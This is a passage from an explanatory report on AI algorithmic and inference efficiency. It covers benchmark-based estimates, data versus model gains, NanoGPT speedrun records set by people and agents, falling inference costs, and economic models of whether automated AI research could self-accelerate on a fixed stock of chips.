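Low pretraining loss is only useful if it makes models better at tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress by test results instead. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models score near 100%, so comparing models over a longer period requires combining many benchmarks. The researchers collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fitted one ability number for each model and one difficulty number for each benchmark, so that a model scores about 50% when the two are equal. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's ability.

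To separate algorithms from compute, they assumed a simple relationship:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a given increase in compute raises ability, and b is the quality of the method. The estimate of k comes from families of Llama models, which Meta trained with the same recipe at several sizes. Within a family, b stays the same, so any difference in ability comes from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year.

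The estimate depends heavily on k, which is estimated from three families of four models each. The Llama 2 models give a gain of 4-fold a year, and the Llama 3.1 models give 20-fold. Extra compute seems to have improved ability less in Llama 3.1, so the calculation attributes more of the industry's progress to algorithms. With statistical error included, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold a year. A 1-fold gain would mean no progress in algorithms, which is hard to believe, and the researchers are more suspicious of the high figures from Llama 3.1.

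This sixfold gain is not comparable to the estimates based on loss, for two further reasons. First, benchmark scores also reflect training after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Another estimate, by Ho and Arden Berg, equates the move to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Second, reasoning models use much more compute when they run, so some of that gain comes from compute used after training.

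The method also treats k as the same for every generation of algorithms, which assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at all scales. The researchers say they made this assumption because they had too little data to test alternatives. If better algorithms help more at large scale, some of the sixfold gain is due to the growth of training runs.

### Data against models

Patel and Han (2026) asked which kind of improvement had mattered most in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public dataset to represent the state of the art. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The first dataset, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, Ultra-FineWeb, draws on the whole web,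 with a trained filter picking the text that most improves a model.

They then trained combinations of recipes and datasets, such as a 2019 model on 2025 data, with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP each. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. This made the results noisier, so they repeated runs.

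At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, six years of improvements in data had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, and six years of improvements in models had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute. The two gains hardly depended on each other. If they multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Most of the gain came from choosing better text.

The gain from filtering training data may not carry over to the models that companies sell. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a lot. A large model can learn from mediocre text without losing much, and it needs far more text. Companies also train their models on up to 100 times as much text as Chinchilla scaling suggests, because a smaller model with extra training is cheaper to run. Strict filtering would leave them so little text that they would have to reuse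 it dozens of times, which works less well than using a larger, lower-quality collection. Forethought cites a recent paper which claims that, with enough compute, not filtering at all works best.

Results from larger runs loosely fit this. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison by Jeffrey Li and others at 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. But Li's team claimed a tenfold gain for its own new dataset, so good data was still valuable at that scale.

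The gains from filtering therefore probably shrink as compute increases, while those from the Transformer grow. Results from small models will tend to overstate how much filtering helps at larger scales and understate how much the Transformer does.

Patel and Han also ask whether good text will run out. Companies now train on text that other models wrote, but the experiment did not test how well this works. If it works poorly, the main source of these gains could stall, because sorting a fixed collection of text can improve it only so much. But the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has noted that much past work on data consisted of trying different mixes and measuring the results. Automated researchers should be good at that, if they have the compute to run the tests.

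### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Its main track began with a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The hardware and the target stay the same, so any speedup comes from better software.

METR (2026) reviewed all 77 speedrun records from May 2024 to March 2026. In that time, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Techniques taken from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0-fold, and ideas invented for the speedrun gave 1.6-fold. Most of the gain therefore came from applying or adapting research that already existed.

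Over a longer period, the pace looks slower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 700-fold improvement since GPT-2, but that figure measures time on fixed hardware, so it includes gains from making a chip do more operations per second, such as by using less precise numbers. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach uses the speedrun as a second test of his theory and puts the fall in cost at about 75-fold. In both analyses, the number of operations needed has fallen by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year.

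Many of the improvements are small. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes from 2025 that together saved about 28 seconds. Changes to the learning method saved 19 of those seconds and faster code saved 9, and no single change saved more than 4. A few ideas had a much wider effect. Developers later used the Muon optimiser, which a contributor invented for the third record, to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models.

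METR found that AI agents had set four of the records by March 2026, all with a human co-contributor. One agent rewrote a piece of low-level code, and another found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months. METR judged that none of the four was a deep idea, but many recent human records were no deeper. In June an AI system from Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a post listed by Backlist (2026). By August there were five AI contributions, which METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) describes as a fairly small share of overall progress.

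METR also ran its own agents, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds. METR (2026) estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that people need about 16 hours of work, worth $2,400, for each 1% improvement. The best agents, running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found real improvements and were better value than people up to a budget of about $3,000, beyond which people would have achieved more for the same money. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the agents' cost in most runs, although METR thinks a better setup would reduce this.

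Agents have done better on a separate track that counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimiser and a few settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that coding agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using 14,000 hours on H200 chips, and reduced the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. People have since reached 2,600. In a later test of 18 models, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the best agent got to 2,726, which is 82% of the way from the starting point of 3,290 to the human record. So a good agent can now rediscover or match most of what people have found on this narrow problem, but it needs a great many experiments to do so.

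In October 2026, the main record fell from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds. Brunborg achieved this sixfold gain in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026) by giving the model hints that the program looks up from short runs of consecutive words. The total speedup since May 2024 is now about 400-fold. One person's idea produced a larger speedup than all the other improvements since the start of 2025 combined, which is a reason not to extrapolate any smooth trend in algorithms.

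It also shows why speedrun results may not carry over to large models. A small model spends much of its brief training learning which words tend to follow which, so a lookup table greatly reduces the training it needs. A model with a thousand times more training learns those patterns anyway, so the table would probably help it much less, though a seven-second run can't show whether that's true.

### What a fixed stock of chips would leave

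The estimates look less contradictory once they are sorted by whether compute was rising or fixed.

| Estimate | Compute in the comparison | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | rising, 2012–2023 | 2.5 to 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | rising, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, from benchmarks | rising, leading models | about 6 (1 to 50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | fixed at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP | about 1.3 |
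| Patel and Han | fixed at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | about 1.9 |
| NanoGPT analyses, to early 2026 | small model, fixed target | 1.6 to 1.7 |

The central estimates are all above 2 when compute rises and all below 2 at a fixed small scale. This is what one would expect if many gains depend on scale, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

Some of what people count as software progress is therefore due to hardware. Forethought calculated how much from the first version of Gundlach's paper, whose figures ran to 2025 and have since changed. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew at its historical rate. If compute had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, roughly half as fast.

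That makes it much harder for efficiency gains to replace growth in hardware. The company in the earlier example triples both its chips and its efficiency every year, so its effective compute grows ninefold. To keep up that growth without adding chips, it seemed to need research that moves twice as fast. But if half of the doublings in efficiency came from bigger training runs, its efficiency would grow only 1.7-fold a year without more chips, and research would have to move four times as fast.

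The company would keep the gains it already had. A Transformer trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would still be vastly better than an LSTM, but its advantage would stop widening. The company could also make its largest run several times larger on the same machines by cutting back on experiments, since final runs take only a small share of research compute. It could do that only once, and it would then have fewer experiments to help it find the next improvement.

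Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on chips or energy could substantially slow algorithmic progress. They add that such limits would make good ideas harder to find, because a method that works best at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test. Their work is the best evidence from the history of training for the view that compute limits self-improvement.

Forethought thinks the same facts could support the opposite conclusion. If each level of compute opens up a new set of useful algorithms, a company whose hardware stopped growing today would be working at a level that researchers have hardly explored. Nobody has spent ten years looking for methods that only help at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A large team of AI researchers might find many of them, and past rates of discovery at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP would be a poor guide to how many there are. This is possible, but so far the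 argument rests on what nobody has explored, whereas researchers have measured the slower progress at small fixed scales.

The history of pretraining also leaves out much of what has improved models recently, such as reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems, so it works only if the model can already solve some of them. Forethought thinks such methods probably depend strongly on scale, but no one has published a curve showing how their compute-equivalent gain changes with compute.

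Another objection to all these measurements is that much architecture research was never mainly meant to save compute. Patel and Han argue that its larger contribution was to make more compute usable. As models and clusters of machines grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and chips can sit idle for lack of data. Better normalisation, attention methods that skip some of the text, and low-level code such as FlashAttention all reduce these problems. Such work looks almost worthless in a test at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, where the problems hardly arise, but without it a company might be unable to train at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP however many chips it owned.

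So the 3.7-fold gain from models understates what architecture research has done for the industry. But that research gives less support to the idea that better software can replace new hardware, because methods that remove obstacles to larger training runs are worth most when a company has more machines to use. With a fixed stock of chips, a company would benefit from them only if its existing runs were still wasting capacity or it wanted to combine machines that had been working separately.

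## Inference efficiency: how cheaper running adds research labour

With the same chips, a company can run more copies of a model if inference becomes more efficient, whereas better training improves the model itself. If the copies can do research, each gain in inference efficiency adds research labour without requiring more chips.

### Counting AI researchers

The size of the AI workforce follows from a simple division:

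number of AI researchers = compute set aside for them ÷ compute each one needs

If each AI researcher needs half as much compute to run, the same machines can run twice as many. The compute each one needs depends on the compute per token and how many tokens the work takes, so a company can try to reduce either.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold enough of these chips to fill about 48,000 racks of 72. Suppose a company runs AI researchers on 500 of these racks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts a Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100s, so 500 racks would be roughly 5% of the compute OpenAI used at the time. Suppose also that each researcher writes 35 tokens per second and, like a typical coding agent, reads 25,000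 tokens for every 1,000 it writes.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output of one rack | 6 billion tokens per second ÷ 48,000 | 125,000 tokens per second |
| Output of 500 racks | 500 × 125,000 | 62.5 million tokens per second |
| Workforce | 62.5 million ÷ 35 | about 1.8 million |

Software that halved the compute per token would raise the workforce from 1.8 million to 3.6 million. If a model instead needed half as many tokens per task, the workforce would stay at 1.8 million, but each researcher would finish twice as many tasks.

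The number of researchers depends heavily on the type of work. An agent deep in a long project might read 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, and at that ratio the same racks support only about 150,000 researchers. Larger models also need more compute per token, and Epoch AI thinks Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that all the AI memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open ones.

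Copies also work at different speeds from people, so Epoch AI divided the tokens that OpenAI's models could process in a day by the number a person gets through reading, thinking and writing. This gave about 7 million "digital workers", an estimate that applies only to tasks AI can already do. AI 2027 forecast that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its compute.

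### Where the savings come from

A model first reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chips busy with arithmetic. It then writes one token at a time, and for every token the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory. For Kimi K2.6, that means fetching 500 gigabytes, which takes a rack about 0.87 milliseconds. A single user would get at most about 1,150 tokens per second from the whole rack. But one fetch can serve many users. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, about 870 people sharing the rack could in theory get nearly 670,000 tokens per second in total. Beyond that number of users, arithmetic becomes the limit and extra users only slow each other down. Epoch AI estimates the practical output at about 400,000 tokens per second.

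Sparse models, such as mixture-of-experts designs, need less arithmetic. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives the example of a DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, an 18-fold reduction. The saving over an equally good conventional model is smaller, because that model would need fewer than 671 billion parameters. The chips still have to hold all the sparse model's parameters in memory.

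Lower precision means storing each parameter in fewer bits. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and would take up 2,000 at 16 bits. At 4 bits, the chips have a quarter as much data to move, and they can do low-precision arithmetic faster.

Companies also use large models to train small ones, a method called distillation. The large model writes worked solutions, and the small one learns to imitate them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that below some size a model probably can't be a good general agent.

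Other savings come from better use of memory. The chips store intermediate results for earlier text, called the KV cache, and read them back for each new token. Kimi K2.6 compresses this cache, which takes extra arithmetic but saves far more in memory traffic. Draft models, like the one Sol redesigned for OpenAI, let a single fetch of the parameters produce several tokens, which raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. These gains overlap, because once memory is no longer the bottleneck, further savings in memory traffic don't increase output.

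Finally, a model can learn to reach an answer in fewer words. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 got the same score with about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, because OpenAI charges more per token for GPT-5.2.

### How fast the cost is falling

Emberson and Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Their estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, as Roodman and Bye (2026) explain in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) repeats an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level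 science. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% in January 2025 at about $0.30 per question, and GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well in mid-2026 for $0.0004. The price fell about 725-fold in under 18 months, much faster than the average.

These are prices, which can fall because chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes using data from April 2024 to November 2025. They first looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. Competition between hosts should keep those prices close to cost, so if prices across the whole market fell faster, shrinking profit margins probably explain the difference. They then removed the yearly 30% fall in hardware prices and treated the rest as software progress. The table applies their method to GPQA Diamond and AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems.

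| Cause | GPQA Diamond, fall per year | AIME, fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Software | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| All three multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

When the stock of chips is fixed, only software gains add researchers. With a threefold software gain each year, the 1.8 million researchers in the example would become 5.4 million after one year on the same 500 racks. Removing the same hardware gain from Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold figure would leave about ninefold, but an unknown part of that comes from competition.

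The threefold estimate is rough, with 90% ranges of about 1.5 to 7 for GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 8 for AIME. It applies only to the best-value models at each date. Across all the open models in the GPQA data, the cost of a given score did not fall once the researchers adjusted for cheaper hardware. The estimate also includes gains from better training, since a small model trained on better data can replace a larger one. Multiplying it by the training gains in the previous section would therefore count some progress twice.

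Benchmarks may also exaggerate the decline, because distilled models do particularly well on them and some models have seen the questions in training. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from 3,208 models and found that prices adjusted for quality roughly halved in a year. Excluding benchmarks with signs of such contamination changed the yearly rate by two-thirds. The index covers the whole market, not just the cheapest way to reach a score, which probably explains much of the gap between halving and a 13-fold fall.

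Another limit, which METR (2026) points out, is that this kind of measure works only for scores a model can reach. A company can't use a 13-fold fall in the cost of answering exam questions to estimate what it would cost to automate research that no model could do before.

When hardware isn't fixed, the number of AI researchers it can run grows faster than its arithmetic capacity, because newer machines also have more memory and faster links between chips, which matter a lot for agents with long contexts. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the latest year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A halt in chip production would therefore reduce the growth of the AI workforce by more than one would estimate from arithmetic capacity alone.

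### What uses the savings up

A company can spend the savings from cheaper inference on running more automated researchers or on letting each one think for longer. Zhu found that the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on a benchmark costs 3 to 18 times more each year. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending, but the share was much smaller on AIME and a set of software tasks.

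The philosopher Toby Ord worries that if the cost of the best agents grows faster than the length of the tasks they can complete, each new generation will be able to do more but will be less competitive with people on price. Epoch AI replies that the high cost is temporary, since the price of any given ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Falling prices help customers who can wait, but they help less with self-improvement, because a company trying to build the next model wants its best current model to do the research, and so pays the launch price.

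Reinforcement learning increases demand for inference in two ways. During training, the model uses inference to generate very large numbers of attempts at each problem. Afterwards, it tends to write longer answers, because much of the gain comes from learning to use more steps. Ord estimated the returns from charts OpenAI published with its o1 model. On AIME, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half the first, so matching the larger gain would take 100², or 10,000, times more training. Epoch AI doubts this figure because the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. It also cites a newer training method with more than twice the slope of an older one. Even if Ord is right, cheaper inference lowers the cost of this training, so spending the savings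 on more of it still improves the model.

Running several agents at once can use compute even faster. The investor Tunguz reports that a top OpenAI researcher now directs four agents in parallel, and that a 40-fold increase in spending on compute yielded three times as many hours of work. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

Customers may take the largest share. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that token use was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. Meeting that demand would take another threefold gain each year from software, about as much as Gundlach and colleagues measured. On these figures, customers could absorb the whole software gain and leave no extra capacity for research. The comparison is loose, because nobody outside the companies knows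 how much of the growth comes from small, cheap models. But Anthropic has already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours.

### Agents and people on the same budget

Extra AI researchers are worth having only if they achieve more than people would for the same money. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure called the **expenditure horizon**, which is the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress on a problem. The best agents' horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun is about $3,000, and they beat people on budgets below that.

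In METR's test, six models each worked alone for up to five days and could spend up to $10,000, with 32 H100s for their experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a real improvement of about 1%, while Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300 and a real improvement of about 1.5%. METR values all the human work on the speedrun at about $250,000.

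The dollar amounts depend heavily on the estimated cost of human labour, which METR rounded to $2,500 for each 1% improvement. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120 if that cost were $1,000 and rise to $14,400 if it were $10,000.

METR thinks that making the agents cheaper wouldn't dramatically change the horizon, partly because most of the money went on experiments. Halving the price of inference would cut the cost of a typical run by only 5 to 15%. The agents also ran short of good ideas. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, mostly by varying a few settings. For the newer models, each doubling of the budget brought roughly the same small gain, so a second copy of an agent added much less than the first.

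Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, sees the same pattern more widely. Agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. Few tasks are possible for agents but more expensive than using people. If so, halving the cost of inference doubles the number of AI researchers but increases their discoveries by much less.

METR tested only one small problem and didn't test people and agents working together, which is how most AI research now happens. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study also left out a newer model, Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says matches earlier performance with 26% fewer computing steps on average.

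*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds the distinction between more researchers and better ones into an economic model. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work each unit of inference compute produces. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually slow the rest, while improving capability alone spreads the same compute over more and more tasks.

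METR's results suggest that capability is a tighter limit than efficiency today, at least on NanoGPT. Tadepalli expects this to change because capability has been improving quickly. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the model's simulations, which leave out the compute needed for experiments and training. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ about tenfold. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware.

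## When software progress can sustain itself on fixed hardware

A company with a fixed stock of chips can still add AI researchers by reducing the computing power each one needs. The extra researchers then look for further reductions, which would make room for still more researchers. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new improvement takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and slows down otherwise.

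### The threshold

Eth and Davidson illustrate this balance with a toy example in their report for Forethought. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples with each doubling of efficiency, while the workforce only doubles.

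Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the difficulty keeps rising at that rate, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The dividing line between progress that speeds up and progress that slows down is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last.

Economists use a general version of this model, which Charles Jones published in 1995:

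growth rate of A = k × L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

- A is algorithmic efficiency, here meaning how many AI researchers a given machine can run.
- L is research labour, the number of researchers at work, whether human or AI.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
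- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.
- k is a constant that sets the overall pace.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L grows in step with A, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers. Putting A in place of L, and writing ∝ for "is proportional to", gives:

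growth rate of A ∝ A<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup> = A<sup>λ−β</sup>

The growth rate rises as efficiency improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is called the **returns to research**, or r, so the threshold between the two cases is r = 1. r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, allowing for duplicated work.

Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Each doubling then takes 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long as the one before.

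| r | Length of each doubling | First five doublings, in months | Time to a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times the last | 12, 16, 22, 29, 39 | 9.9 years |
| 1 | same as the last | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times the last | 12, 10, 8, 7, 5 | 3.5 years |

Below the threshold, efficiency keeps improving, but more and more slowly. Progress over a year can still be very fast. If the first doubling took one month instead of 12, five doublings at r = 0.7 would fit into ten months.

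Above the threshold, doubling times shrink so quickly that the equation gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time (67 months at r = 1.4). No machine can be infinitely efficient, so r has to fall below 1 at some point. Eth and Davidson accept this, but they see no reason why the limit should be only slightly above the level of the first AI systems that can do all AI research.

Duplicated work slows the acceleration but doesn't change the threshold. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.4, each doubling takes 0.91 times as long as the last, instead of 0.82 times.

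This version of the model has research labour as its only input and leaves out experiments, so it predicts the same progress from a million AI researchers whether they share a few machines for testing ideas or have plenty. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the model overstates the case for acceleration if progress depends on experiments and better software doesn't greatly reduce the compute they need. Whitfill and Wu therefore add a second condition, that research labour can readily replace research compute.

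### Estimating r from past research

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the extra researchers must be exactly making up for the extra difficulty. It follows from the equation that

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research labour

If the number of researchers in a field doubles every year while efficiency doubles 1.4 times a year, r is 1.4. So r can be estimated from human research, before AI has taken over any of it. The estimate applies to AI researchers only if ideas get harder to find for them at the same rate as for people.

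Eth and Davidson gathered estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (programs that search for a solution to a list of logical conditions) | 3.5 |
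| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They consider computer vision the most relevant to modern AI. The efficiency of training image-recognition software doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch AI compared this with growth in the number of researchers in the field, and got a range of 0.8 to 2.4 around the central estimate of 1.4. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. It is a typical improvement of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, few of which had much to do with improving algorithms.

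Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what these figures miss. Counting improvements made after training, which multiply the gains from training itself, might double r. Counting new abilities, and not just cheaper versions of old ones, might double it again. That gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. They reduced this to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, because past researchers had more computing power every year, which let them run more experiments and look for better methods at larger scales that nobody had yet explored. All of these adjustments are rough judgements, and the final range extends well above and below the threshold.

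*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the central values run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2, while the range for vision is 0.7 to 2.1. Taken at face value, these figures favour acceleration once AI does all the research, but Ho and Whitfill stress that their data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

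Labour is hard to count because a company's headcount includes many people who do no research, and the average researcher in 2022 may have been better or worse than in 2012. Efficiency is also hard to measure, because the AI workforce grows when models need less compute to run, but most historical data describe how much compute they need to train.

Tadepalli uses a growth rate for research labour of about 2.4-fold a year, based on staff numbers at AI companies since ChatGPT. Dividing the logarithm of each annual efficiency growth factor from the previous sections by the logarithm of 2.4 gives very different values of r.

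| Measure of efficiency | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model at a fixed GPQA Diamond score, software only | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Tadepalli's average of four estimates | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Patel and Han, training at a fixed 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | 1.9-fold | 0.7 |
| NanoGPT speedrun, operations needed | 1.6 to 1.7-fold | 0.6 |

The first row measures the right kind of efficiency, but over a period when companies were increasing training compute. The last two rows come from small models at a fixed scale or target, which is closer to a world without new chips, and both fall below 1. They probably understate r, since most of the staff in the calculation were working on much larger models. Staff also grew more slowly before ChatGPT, and slower growth in labour would raise r. None of the four rows measures how efficiently models run when training compute is fixed, which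 is the quantity used in the theory. The historical record therefore puts r near 1, but doesn't show whether it is above or below 1.

### More researchers and better ones

The equation also treats research labour as a headcount. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation likewise implies that enough copies of a weak model could replace a strong one.

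Tadepalli's own model therefore has two versions of r, and progress on fixed hardware keeps accelerating only if both exceed 1. The first, efficiency returns, is the r of the simple model and measures how quickly the AI workforce grows as research accumulates. Its baseline estimate is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. At that baseline, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI researchers about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to maintain the pace of progress.

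Capability returns measure how quickly AI takes over the tasks that still need people. Tadepalli estimates them from METR's time horizon, the length of tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. Each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work it couldn't do before.

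Tadepalli also assumes that research tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the few that people still do hold back all the others, and reducing their number helps a lot. This gives a baseline of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. At the baseline, each doubling of cumulative research makes the ceiling that human work sets on AI research about 11 times higher. A company would approach that ceiling only if it had enough AI researchers to do all the other tasks.

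Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which used combinations of values drawn from ranges that cover the published evidence. This figure is the share of combinations in which the model accelerates, not the probability of an acceleration. The capability estimate is also less certain than its distance above 1 suggests, because it relies on research task lengths inferred from 96 tasks in METR's tests, and a company's hardest problems may not resemble those at all.

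### Several loops at once

Cunningham and colleagues break the process into links that a company could measure separately. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along a loop to get its strength.

Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's capability by 2%, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.3%. The loop through capability then has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Efficiency also affects discovery directly, because past ideas can make new ones easier or harder to find. If this second loop has a strength of 0.5, the total strength is 1.1.

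Progress accelerates when the total strength of the feedback loops is above 1, because the percentage growth rate rises only if 1% higher efficiency brings more than 1% more improvement per month. The simple model is a special case with a direct loop of strength 1 − β and a loop through AI labour of strength λ, so the total exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

This approach also includes the loop in which revenue from better models pays for more chips. That loop could raise the total above 1 when the software loop alone falls short, so a total above 1 wouldn't show that software could have accelerated without new hardware.

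To put numbers on the software loop, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three terms:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research corresponds to r, except that research effort here includes machines as well as people. They set it to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. For the last term they use scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rise by about 4.5 points when effective compute doubles. They have almost no evidence for the middle term, so they calculate the minimum value that would sustain the pace of progress. Each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which roughly doubles research effort.

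They then compare this with recent experience. Anthropic's models gained 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at Anthropic have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. If AI gave them no help at the start, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. An increase of 15% per point would have made them about 12 times as productive.

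Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is probably too high. Engineering is also only one part of research, so total research effort has risen less than engineers' productivity. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

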